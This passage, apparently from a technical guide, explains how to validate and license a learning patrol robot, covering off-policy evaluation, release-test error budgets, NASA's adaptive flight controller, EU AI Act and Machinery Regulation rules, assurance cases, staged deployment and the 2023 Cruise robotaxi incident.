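Suppose retraining raises the probability of turning back from 5% to 50% and lowers the probabilities of the other three actions in proportion. Each logged decision to turn back then gets a weight of 0.50 / 0.05 = 10, and every other decision gets a weight of 0.50 / 0.95, or about 0.53. In 10,000 logged decisions, the robot turned back 500 times. It came too close to somebody in 5 of those 500 cases and in none of the others. The old policy's rate of coming too close was therefore 5 / 10,000, or 0.05%, and the estimated rate for the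 new policy is 5 × 10 / 10,000, or 0.5%.

That estimate comes from only five events, so its standard error is about 45% of its value. If the new policy made 10,000 decisions itself, it would produce about 50 such events, and the standard error would be about 14%. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020), which uses the same formula, warns that the estimate varies a lot when the logged probabilities are small.

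If the log contained no such events, the tester could claim a rate below about 0.03% for the old policy, but only below 0.3% for the new one. This is because the new policy turns back ten times as often, and all the undetected risk might come from turning back.

The weights must use the probabilities of the actions that the robot carried out. If the limiter deleted two actions and rescaled the probabilities of the rest, the log must record the rescaled values.

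### Where the logs run out

Reweighting can't estimate what happens after an action that the old policy never took. Suppose the new policy squeezes between two parked vehicles 20% of the time, and the old one never did. No logged decision has that action, so the estimate counts it as harmless. A low average weight can reveal this problem. The weights should average about 1, but here they average about 0.8 because a fifth of the new policy's behaviour is missing from the log.

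Long sequences cause a different problem, because the weights of whole runs can vary enormously. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review, describes how to calculate these weights, again by multiplying the weights of the steps. On a round of 20 junctions, the old policy most often turns back once. If the chance of turning back at each junction rises from 5% to 50%, such a round gets a weight of about 0.00005, while a round in which the robot turns back ten times gets about 16 million.

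A fleet of 20 patrol robots completes about 73,000 rounds a year. A year's log would probably contain no round with eight or more turns back, but the new policy turns back at least eight times in 87% of its rounds. The reweighted log would therefore miss most of the new policy's behavior.

Smaller changes lose much less. This table gives the approximate number of rounds by the new policy that would be as informative as the year's log:

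| New probability of turning back | Weight of each turn back | Equivalent rounds, out of 73,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.2 | 70,000 |
| 10% | 2 | 26,000 |
| 20% | 4 | 31 |
| 50% | 10 | less than 1 |

At open junctions, the operator's mix requirement already limits turning back to 10%, so a policy that meets it stays in the top two rows there. The estimate also assumes that the site hasn't changed since the robot recorded the log.

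### Approving a policy on a lower bound

In 2015, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh turned these estimates into a rule for accepting updates. As *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) explains, their high-confidence off-policy evaluation uses the old policy's logs to calculate a lower bound on the new policy's performance. High-confidence policy improvement then installs the new policy only if this bound meets a required level, such as the old policy's performance.

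Developers have to use one part of the log to choose the candidate and another to calculate its bound. If they tried 100 candidates on the same data, the highest score would probably be due partly to luck.

The choice of bound can decide the outcome. Suppose the patrol robot reached its next checkpoint on time after 80% of 10,000 logged decisions, and reweighting gives 85% for a new policy with a largest weight of 10. Three common methods give these 95% lower bounds:

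| Method | What it uses | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | only the range of the weighted results | 73% |
| Empirical Bernstein | the range and the observed variance | 79% |
| Student's t-test | the variance, assuming a roughly normal average | 82% |

The new policy would pass only the t-test. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* uses this test because it performs well and needs little computation, but notes that weighted results often have heavy upper tails, meaning that a few rare results are very large. A sample that misses them usually underestimates the average. A low estimate is cautious for a reward, but for a collision rate it makes the new policy look safer than it is, so a validator should be much more reluctant to use the t-test for collision rates.

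Another approach is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the log at random to see how much the estimate varies. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) uses a version of it to decide whether a driving policy may replace its predecessor. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) combines it with a learned model of the environment and describes the resulting bounds as approximate. Errors in that model are another reason to be cautious about rare failures.

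### Why repeated release tests protect less and less

If a developer submits 20 unacceptable updates and each has an independent 5% chance of passing the release test, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If each of the 20 updates has only a 10% chance of being unacceptable, the probability that at least one unacceptable update passes drops to about 10%. Careful development therefore reduces the risk, but the risk still grows with every release.

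Protection can also erode even if every test result is correct. Suppose the release test accepts a new version if it fails at most 20% more often than the previous one. Twenty such updates can raise the failure rate from 0.1% to 3.8%. Medical regulators call this bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) found in simulations that it occurred regularly under approval rules with no guaranteed error rate. Two rules that limit bad approvals over the whole series of updates controlled it and still approved most of the useful ones.

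A validator can avoid this drift by comparing every version with the written requirement, or with one fixed earlier version. Solving the 64% problem requires an error budget, which divides the permitted error among the updates. If the total permitted error is 5% and 20 updates are planned, each test may have an error rate of 0.25%. To support a failure rate below 0.1%, each update needs about 5,990 runs without a failure instead of 2,995.

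If nobody knows how many updates will follow, each test can use a smaller share of the budget than the one before. Halving the share each time, as for repeated repairs, eventually requires many more clean runs than shrinking it in proportion to 1/k² for update number k. The twentieth update would need about 16,900 clean runs with halving and about 9,500 with the 1/k² rule.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such procedures control the error rate only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. A site that changes with the seasons breaks this condition. The budget also can't make up for testing on scenarios that the developer has already seen. If the patrol robot fails in 60 of 3,000 scenarios and the developer trains on those 60, the next version may pass all 3,000 but still fail in about 2% of new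 ones.

The old scenarios are still useful for checking that the robot hasn't lost an ability, but estimating its failure rate requires new ones. A validator who can't create a new set for every attempt can reuse one until a version passes, then retire it, as long as the developer learns only that a version failed, not where. Dividing the error budget among the attempts is then enough, because the developer has learned nothing else about the scenarios.

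Limiting how much each retraining can change the robot's action probabilities keeps the old logs informative, but is less effective at controlling rare risks. Even if no action becomes more than 10% more probable at any decision, the probability of a given failure over 20 decisions can still rise by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. The limit should apply to the total change since the last fully tested version, because small changes accumulate. It also has to hold in situations the logs don't cover, because retraining can change the robot's behavior there too.

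### Learning steps that need no new proof

Some changes are safe without a retest. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2000) studies agents whose plans are finite-state automata. Each plan lists the agent's states, the actions permitted in each state and the conditions for moving between states. Before the agent starts work, a model checker proves that the plan meets certain rules. The agent then learns by editing the plan.

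Deleting a transition between states, or narrowing the condition for it, doesn't break any rule that the checker has proved about the plan's possible action sequences. The edited plan allows only sequences that the old plan allowed, and those all obeyed the rules. In Gordon's example, a planetary lander with a damaged transmitter can delete its transmit action without a new proof. Adding a transition or widening a condition may break a proved rule.

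Moving a condition from one transition to another preserves bans, such as "the rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting", if the move makes nothing new reachable. But it can break a rule that something must eventually happen, because the agent may now repeat other actions forever. For edits that aren't guaranteed to preserve a rule, Gordon gives methods that recheck only the affected part of the plan. In one experiment, this was up to half a billion times faster than a full check.

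Retraining a neural network can change the robot's behaviour in every situation at once, so it is not one of these edits. Gordon's results apply more naturally to the limiter's list of permitted actions. Removing an action from that list preserves every ban, but adding one requires a new proof.

Removing an action can still raise the risk. In the two-action crossing, banning the robot from passing left would make it always pass right, nearly tripling the share of crossings that end in contact, from about 1.0% to 2.9%. The proven worst case would still hold. Gordon's guarantees cover which sequences can occur, but not how often each one does.

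### NASA's controller that learned in flight

NASA tested online learning on a modified F-15 fighter whose neural network adjusted the flight controls during flight, to help the pilot control the aircraft if it was damaged. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues, working on the same programme, wrote that such controllers are safe to use only with proper verification and validation. A mathematical proof guaranteed that the network's weights and the control error would stay bounded, but an aircraft can still be hard to fly when the error is bounded.

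*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes how engineers limited the damage the network could do. The network ran on a single computer with no duplicate, and the engineers worried most about a "hardover", a sudden and sustained wrong command. The first safeguard switched to the conventional controls when the aircraft left a set range of speeds, angles and accelerations. In simulation, it acted too late. It triggered at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g.

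The engineers then added a limiter that acted on the commands themselves. The network could change its commands quickly within a window that moved slowly. If the commands kept moving in one direction, they reached the edge of the window, and the limiter slowed them and stopped the network from learning. If this continued for a fraction of a second, the conventional controls took over. With the limiter, the same fault produced only about 2.3 g.

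To test the limiter, the engineers inserted a hardover at every half-second of a simulated manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre gave 40 runs. They did not fly conditions in which the simulated load exceeded 80% of the design limit. They made an exception only if further analysis traced the excess to the scripted stick movements and new runs with a pilot's recorded inputs stayed within the 80% threshold. In a few cases the limiter was too strict and switched the network off almost immediately.

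These tests covered what the network could do to the aircraft, but they couldn't show that learning would help the pilot. In flight, it helped only partly. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* that two pilots flew in formation while the software held one tail surface still to imitate a failure. With the network on, the pilots' ratings showed no consistent improvement. The aircraft generally responded better in pitch but also tended to roll back and forth as the pilot tried to correct it.

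The pilots were learning too. On a scale where lower is better, one pilot first rated the aircraft 6 and 5 on two tasks with the simulated failure and no adaptation. On a later flight with the same failure, he rated it 3 and 3. Testing the network only on the later flight would have made the pilot's improvement look like the network's. People who work around a patrol robot also get used to it, so the update may not be the cause if near misses fall after it.

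An online version of the patrol robot could use a similar limiter. If the probability of turning back drifted towards 10%, the software would stop the learning. If the drift continued, it would return control to a frozen policy. This would protect the mix without anyone having to predict what the robot will learn.

### Skills lost after an update

A robot that learns a new task can get worse at old ones, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Recent results for vision-language-action models appear to conflict. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found that large pretrained models forget much less than small ones trained from scratch. Two months later, *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) reported severe forgetting when developers simply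 trained such models on one set of real-world demonstrations after another. The later paper argues that earlier evaluations made the models look more robust than they are.

Both can be right, since a model can forget less than a small network and still forget too much for a working robot. The training method also matters. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) presents these models as natural continual learners when they are trained by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the robot practises with its current policy instead of copying new demonstrations, which probably keeps each update closer to what it already does. But practising on site is risky, so the robot needs its limiter during training.

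A model can score poorly after an update and still have the knowledge being tested. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that training a vision-language model only on robot movements cut its score on POPE, a test of whether it recognises objects in images, from 88.87% to 0.04%. Since POPE consists of yes-or-no questions, a score near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, and it may still have been able to distinguish the objects. The study of resistant models likewise found that knowledge of earlier tasks remained in the network even when performance seemed to fall. A lost skill may therefore be quick to restore, but the robot on site can't use it until then.

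Release tests should report each skill separately. Suppose a patrol robot has ten skills, each with a 90% success rate. After an update, nine rise to 97% and one falls to 40%. The average rises to 91.3%, so the update would pass a test that checks only the average.

Such a large loss is easy to detect. If the tester requires at least 8 successes in 10 runs, the damaged skill passes only about 1% of the time, while an unchanged skill with a 90% success rate passes 93% of the time. With ten unchanged skills, however, at least one would fail in about half of all release tests, so the tester needs to plan a second batch of runs for any skill that fails.

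### What the law says about learning after release

Under Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. If the system keeps learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. Article 15(4) also requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs affect later inputs, as could happen with a robot that retrains on its own logs.

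The US Food and Drug Administration proposed a similar arrangement for medical software in 2019. As *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* describes it, the manufacturer states in advance which changes it plans and how it will keep the device safe and effective after making them. For the patrol robot, the plan could allow monthly retraining with the same limiter and no new actions, and specify the fresh scenarios and error budget for each release.

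Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026). The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves Articles 43(4) and 15(4) unchanged. It delays the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

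The amendments also moved machinery, including most industrial robots, to a part of the AI Act where only a few articles apply directly, and Article 43 is not one of them. The European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including Article 15, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. They don't have to reflect Article 43(4), so a robot maker can't assume that the AI Act's exemption for planned changes will carry over.

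The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, separately defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing a risk, so that the machine needs further protective measures. The risk assessment must cover how a machine that learns is intended to evolve, and learning must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space. A retraining plan written before sale therefore helps under this regulation too. In May 2026, before the omnibus became law, Taylor Wessing (2026) advised manufacturers to base risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear, and to take the state of science and technology into account.

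Some robots may still fall directly under the AI Act. If the patrol robot identified people by their faces at a distance, for example, it could count as high-risk under Annex III. The Act covers high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An operator who retrains the robot every month would have to decide whether any update is such a change.

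In aviation, the omnibus requires future EU rules on AI safety components to take the AI Act's technical requirements into account. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's existing guidance, a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, covers models that developers freeze before approval and excludes those that keep learning in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed in use, from "learning" systems, which need a different approach to safety assurance.

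## Deciding whether the evidence supports deployment

Before the patrol robot may work on the site, someone has to decide whether the evidence about it is good enough. The test counts, proofs and limiter checks rest on different assumptions, so engineers can't simply add them up. They combine the evidence in an assurance case, which Tate (2020), in *T&E of Cognitive EW*, defines as a structured argument that a system is dependable enough to use in a defined context. Tate works at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that advises the US government.

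### A short case for the patrol robot

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes how to build such an argument. Engineers start with a claim about the whole system and break it into smaller claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. They explain why the evidence supports each claim, and they record and answer defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false.

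Suppose the operator wants one robot to patrol the south yard at night, unattended, at up to 1 metre per second. The main claim is that the robot has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of injuring someone in one night. The case might divide it like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Permission ends if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limiter blocks forbidden actions | tests of all 96 cases | its sensors report the situation correctly | a forbidden action reaches the motors |
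| The robot stops 1 metre short of people | braking tests, 3,000 clean encounters with dummies | people approach at no more than 1.5 metres per second | a log shows a smaller gap |
| Contact at this speed rarely injures anyone | impact tests on a dummy with force sensors | the person is standing | contact injures someone |
| The random choice keeps to its intended mix | logged probabilities at each junction | the software settings stay the same | a probability leaves its permitted range |
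| New types of encounter are rare | the site's logs | the site does not change | their monthly share doubles |

Wet ground is one defeater for the second claim. Suppose the robot's scanner detects people up to 5 metres away. On dry ground, the robot needs 1.5 seconds and 1 metre to stop, and a person walking towards it covers 2.25 metres in that time. With the 1-metre gap, the scanner must detect the person at least 4.25 metres away, which is within its range. If wet ground halves the braking force, the required detection distance rises to 6.25 metres, which is beyond the scanner's range. The operator must therefore limit patrols to dry ground, lower the speed further or buy a better scanner.

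Writing the case down also shows how much the main claim depends on the third row. The 3,000 clean encounters with dummies support a contact rate below 0.1%. At about 200 encounters a night, that still allows one contact every five nights. Meeting the limit of 1 in 100,000 therefore requires that fewer than one contact in 20,000 cause an injury. Showing that by testing alone would take about 60,000 harmless impacts, so the argument has to rest mainly on physics, such as the force of a padded bumper at walking pace. The Department of Defense's guidebook warns that overall confidence in an assurance case is hard to assess when parts of it depend on judgement.

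### Adding up the known and the unknown

The testers staged the 3,000 encounters from types already in the logs, so the 0.1% bound covers only those types. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 2% of future encounters will be of new types. If we count every one of those as a failure, the overall failure rate is

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 100%, or about 2.1%.

That is about four failures a night. It is a pessimistic figure, since the robot may handle many new situations well, but the tests give no evidence of that. Nearly all of it comes from the unseen types, so some improvements help far more than others:

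| Change | Known types | Unseen types | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Twice as many clean runs of known types | 0.05% | 2.0% | 2.05% |
| A narrower operating domain that halves the unseen share | 0.10% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| A safe response in 90% of unseen encounters | 0.10% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Even an unlimited number of clean runs of known types would lower the total only to 2%. The guidebook likewise warns that repeating the same conditions gives some data on a system's variability but doesn't adequately characterise it.

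A narrower domain might exclude the gate where delivery drivers park in unpredictable places. A robot can sometimes respond safely without recognising that a situation is new. For example, a limiter with a laser scanner can stop the robot for any object the scanner detects, if stopping there is safe.

The 2.1% relies on an estimate that 2% of encounters are of unseen types. The true share could easily be higher, so 2.1% is not a 95% bound. To get a bound, a tester can fix the list of known types, log another 2,000 independent encounters and count how many are not on the list. If 40 are not, the exact upper bound on the unseen share is 2.7% at 97.5% confidence. At the same confidence, 2,995 runs without a failure put the failure rate for known types below about 0.12%. Each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that either is wrong is at most 5%. Adding them gives an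 overall failure rate below about 2.8% with 95% confidence, as long as the site doesn't change.

Testers can avoid adding 2% for unseen types of encounter by observing the robot in encounters drawn at random from the real site. These include new types in their natural proportion, so a bound calculated from them already covers the unseen share. However, collecting such encounters requires letting the robot onto the site before the case for unattended use is complete.

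### A licence with limits

Tate (2019) argues in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* that the usual sequence of tests, ending in an acceptance test, cannot cover every decision context an autonomous system could face. The system interprets sensor data, weighs goals, chooses actions and may change its own logic after release. Tate instead proposes evidence-based licensure, in which an authority licenses the system for use within limits identified during testing, and evidence continues to accumulate during development and operation.

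Approving a robot for deployment can work like licensing a driver. A licence to drive a car doesn't cover motorcycles, and a car's roadworthiness certificate doesn't cover off-road military use. Some licences might cover only a particular combination of person and machine. The Institute for Defense Analyses also mentions limits on location and weather, like the patrol robot's restriction to the south yard on dry ground.

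Tate also wants testers to examine why a system acted as it did. If a vehicle hits a tree, it may have failed to see the tree, to recognise it, to understand that it was impassable or to plan a path around it. Or it may have chosen to hit the tree to avoid something worse. A tester who knows which of these happened has better grounds for predicting what the vehicle will do near a fence. IDA researchers Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) similarly argue in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* that observed performance alone is not enough to evaluate a system's decisions.

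This is much easier for a robot with separate components for seeing and planning. Ellis and colleagues limit their review of assurance techniques to such designs, partly because people can tell what each component is responsible for. A single network that turns images directly into movements may have no internal signal that means "tree". In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) propose that testers obtain a model of what drives the system's decisions and check that model before relying on it. They warn that developers have already kept testers from seeing inside several otherwise transparent systems by claiming commercial secrecy.

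The proposal for limited licences is better supported, because narrowing the domain directly reduces the share of situations that are unseen. Judging a system by its reasons is promising but harder to put into practice, and Tate reports no trial of it. For the patrol robot, a tester could at least remove a guard from a recorded scene and check whether the action probabilities change. If they don't, the robot probably avoided the guard by luck.

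### What standards and test guidance ask for

UL 4600 is a US standard for products that operate without human supervision, including driverless cars. It requires a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety, and indicators for checking after release whether the safety case's claims still hold. It doesn't set a minimum number of test miles or a pass mark, so the developer of a robot that chooses at random must choose and justify the number of test repeats.

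ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the intended function isn't good enough, such as when a working camera can't tell a dark coat from a hedge. It divides scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and its goal is for developers to shrink both hazardous groups, known and unknown. The standard is for road vehicles, but the same division separates the patrol robot's 0.1% from its 2%.

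Two guides from the University of York offer more detailed procedures. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides templates for arguments about a learned component's requirements, training data, testing and deployment. Its companion, *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, covers the complete system and its surroundings. A developer who used only AMLAS could show that the patrol robot's camera network detects people well and still overlook the forklift behind the robot.

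AMLAS was mainly for networks trained on labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to components that learn by trial and error. The UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) also revised its assurance objectives to suit such components. One of the revised objectives is that "operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated." To meet it, the patrol robot must respond safely to the unseen 2%.

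The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) is the most explicit about its exclusions. It governs tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems under operational conditions, but excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. Its specific advice on random behaviour covers differences between training runs, but not a finished policy that chooses actions at random.

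The manual requires an independent test set that testers never share with developers and that should grow over time. The test plan must also state how often developers train the models and whether they do so during test events. For systems that learn in use, the Department of Defense's guidebook describes test results as only a snapshot. It gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. Testers would then have to check whether it also avoids harmless brown ground.

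Guidance helps only if developers recognise that it applies to them. Porter and colleagues report that when the Pentagon's AI centre asked military programmes whether they involved AI, none replied, although the centre's own count of such programmes was several hundred. Some may have stayed silent for budgetary or political reasons.

### A checklist before deployment

A developer can produce every document that a standard requires without learning whether the robot is safe. For each item in this checklist, the right-hand column gives a sign that the developer has met it only on paper:

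| Item | Evidence that satisfies it | Sign that it exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | acceptable actions for each situation, reviewed by people who work on the site | the list permits everything the robot did in tests |
| Judge of test results | error rates measured on staged failures | nobody has reviewed a sample of the passes |
| Coverage | a list of missing combinations and an estimate of the unseen share | a percentage with no list behind it |
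| Random choice | logged probabilities at each junction and runs with each action forced | every test used the same seed |
| Failure bound | counts of independent scenarios and a stopping plan dated before the first run | abandoned test attempts are missing from the report |
| Search for failures | planted faults that the search found | "no failures found", with no account of where it looked |
| Proof | assumptions measured on the site, with their uncertainty | nobody can say where the model's numbers came from |
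| Limiter | fault tests on the complete robot | all tests gave it perfect positions |
| Version control | the tested and deployed builds are identical | a "minor" update followed the last test |
| Power to stop | a timed drill on a night shift | the only person who may stop the robot works days |

Some of these checks take minutes, such as comparing the two software versions or asking the night guard how to stop the robot. If the guard doesn't know, the robot isn't ready to deploy, even if its failure bound is good.

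### Releasing in stages

The operator can't yet justify unattended patrols, because the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 2.8% and there is little evidence about injuries. Staged release lets the robot gather evidence on the real site while a person limits the harm it can do. Porter and colleagues recommend this for systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly. They base the approach on how hospital doctors are trained. The system learns all its skills, but at first it may use only the least risky one, under supervision. While it works, it records what it would have done with the riskier skills, and it is given more freedom as it shows that it is competent and safe.

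The patrol robot could go through four stages:

1. A person drives the robot while the policy records the actions it would have chosen.
2. The robot patrols the south yard with an attendant who carries a stop button.
3. It patrols the yard unattended while someone monitors it remotely.
4. A fleet of 20 patrols the whole site.

The choices recorded in the first stage show whether the robot chooses forbidden actions, but not what happens after it takes permitted ones. In the second stage, every press of the stop button should count as a failure, because nobody knows what the robot would have done next. Otherwise a watchful attendant would make an unsafe robot look safe. People probably also give a robot more room when an attendant is present, so the failure rate can rise once the robot works alone.

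The operator has to set the rules for advancing and stopping before the first patrol, because a team that has spent a year on the robot will find it easy to dismiss a failure as unrepresentative. A sequential test that distinguishes a failure rate of 0.05% from one of 0.2% provides such rules. At 200 encounters a night, a robot with no failures could advance after ten nights, and each failure would add nearly five more nights. The robot would lose its permission if the third failure came within about 800 encounters or the fourth within about 1,700. Any contact with a person should stop the patrols immediately, regardless of the number of failures.

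These figures assume independent encounters. If failures cluster on foggy nights, both kinds of wrong decision become more likely. Ten nights in July also provide no evidence about November, so the operator should set a minimum period that covers the conditions the licence will allow. The Department of Defense's guidebook suggests plotting failures over time to predict when a system will be good enough, but warns that most models for doing so don't account for changes in the environment.

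Going from one robot to 20 creates situations that no earlier stage included. Suppose two patrol robots meet head-on in the yard. If one passes on its left and the other on its right, both move to the same side. With the intended mix, this happens in 30% of these meetings. The limiters should prevent a collision, but the robots may block each other repeatedly. Porter and colleagues recommend testing autonomous systems together, in simulation and in the field, to find such effects.

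Each stage also needs a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if problems occur. The Department of Defense's manual requires testers to support systems that can do this, and program managers to define what will trigger new tests after release. Returning to the previous policy is safe only if the evidence for it still applies. If the site has added a warehouse since that policy was last tested, returning to it also requires bringing back the attendant.

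### Cruise in San Francisco

On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless taxi rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. In April, Cruise had published *Cruise's Safety Record Over 1 Million Driverless Miles*, which reported that its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in a similar environment, and 73% fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury.

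City agencies objected. The fire department had recorded 55 incidents that year in which driverless cars interfered with its work, for example by blocking fire engines. Most such incidents don't appear in a collision rate, so the company and the city were partly judging the cars against different requirements. A million miles was also too short to settle the question of injuries, since US drivers average less than one injury over that distance.

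Eight days after the vote, California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet after new crashes, and the company agreed. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

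Pulling over was supposed to be the safe response. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, an engineer who led the drafting of UL 4600, argued that a standard fallback such as pulling over is inadequate in complex situations, and that the software had no accurate picture of the scene after the collision. The low collision rate was no evidence of what the car would do after hitting someone. The patrol robot's operator would make the same mistake by assuming, without testing the safe response with a dummy under the wheels, that it works in 90% of unseen encounters.

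The suspension also followed a dispute over disclosure, in which the department accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the crash. If the patrol robot's operator alone decides which events to report, a stopping rule may never take effect, so the robot should send its logs directly to someone who can withdraw its permission and whose pay doesn't depend on the deployment.
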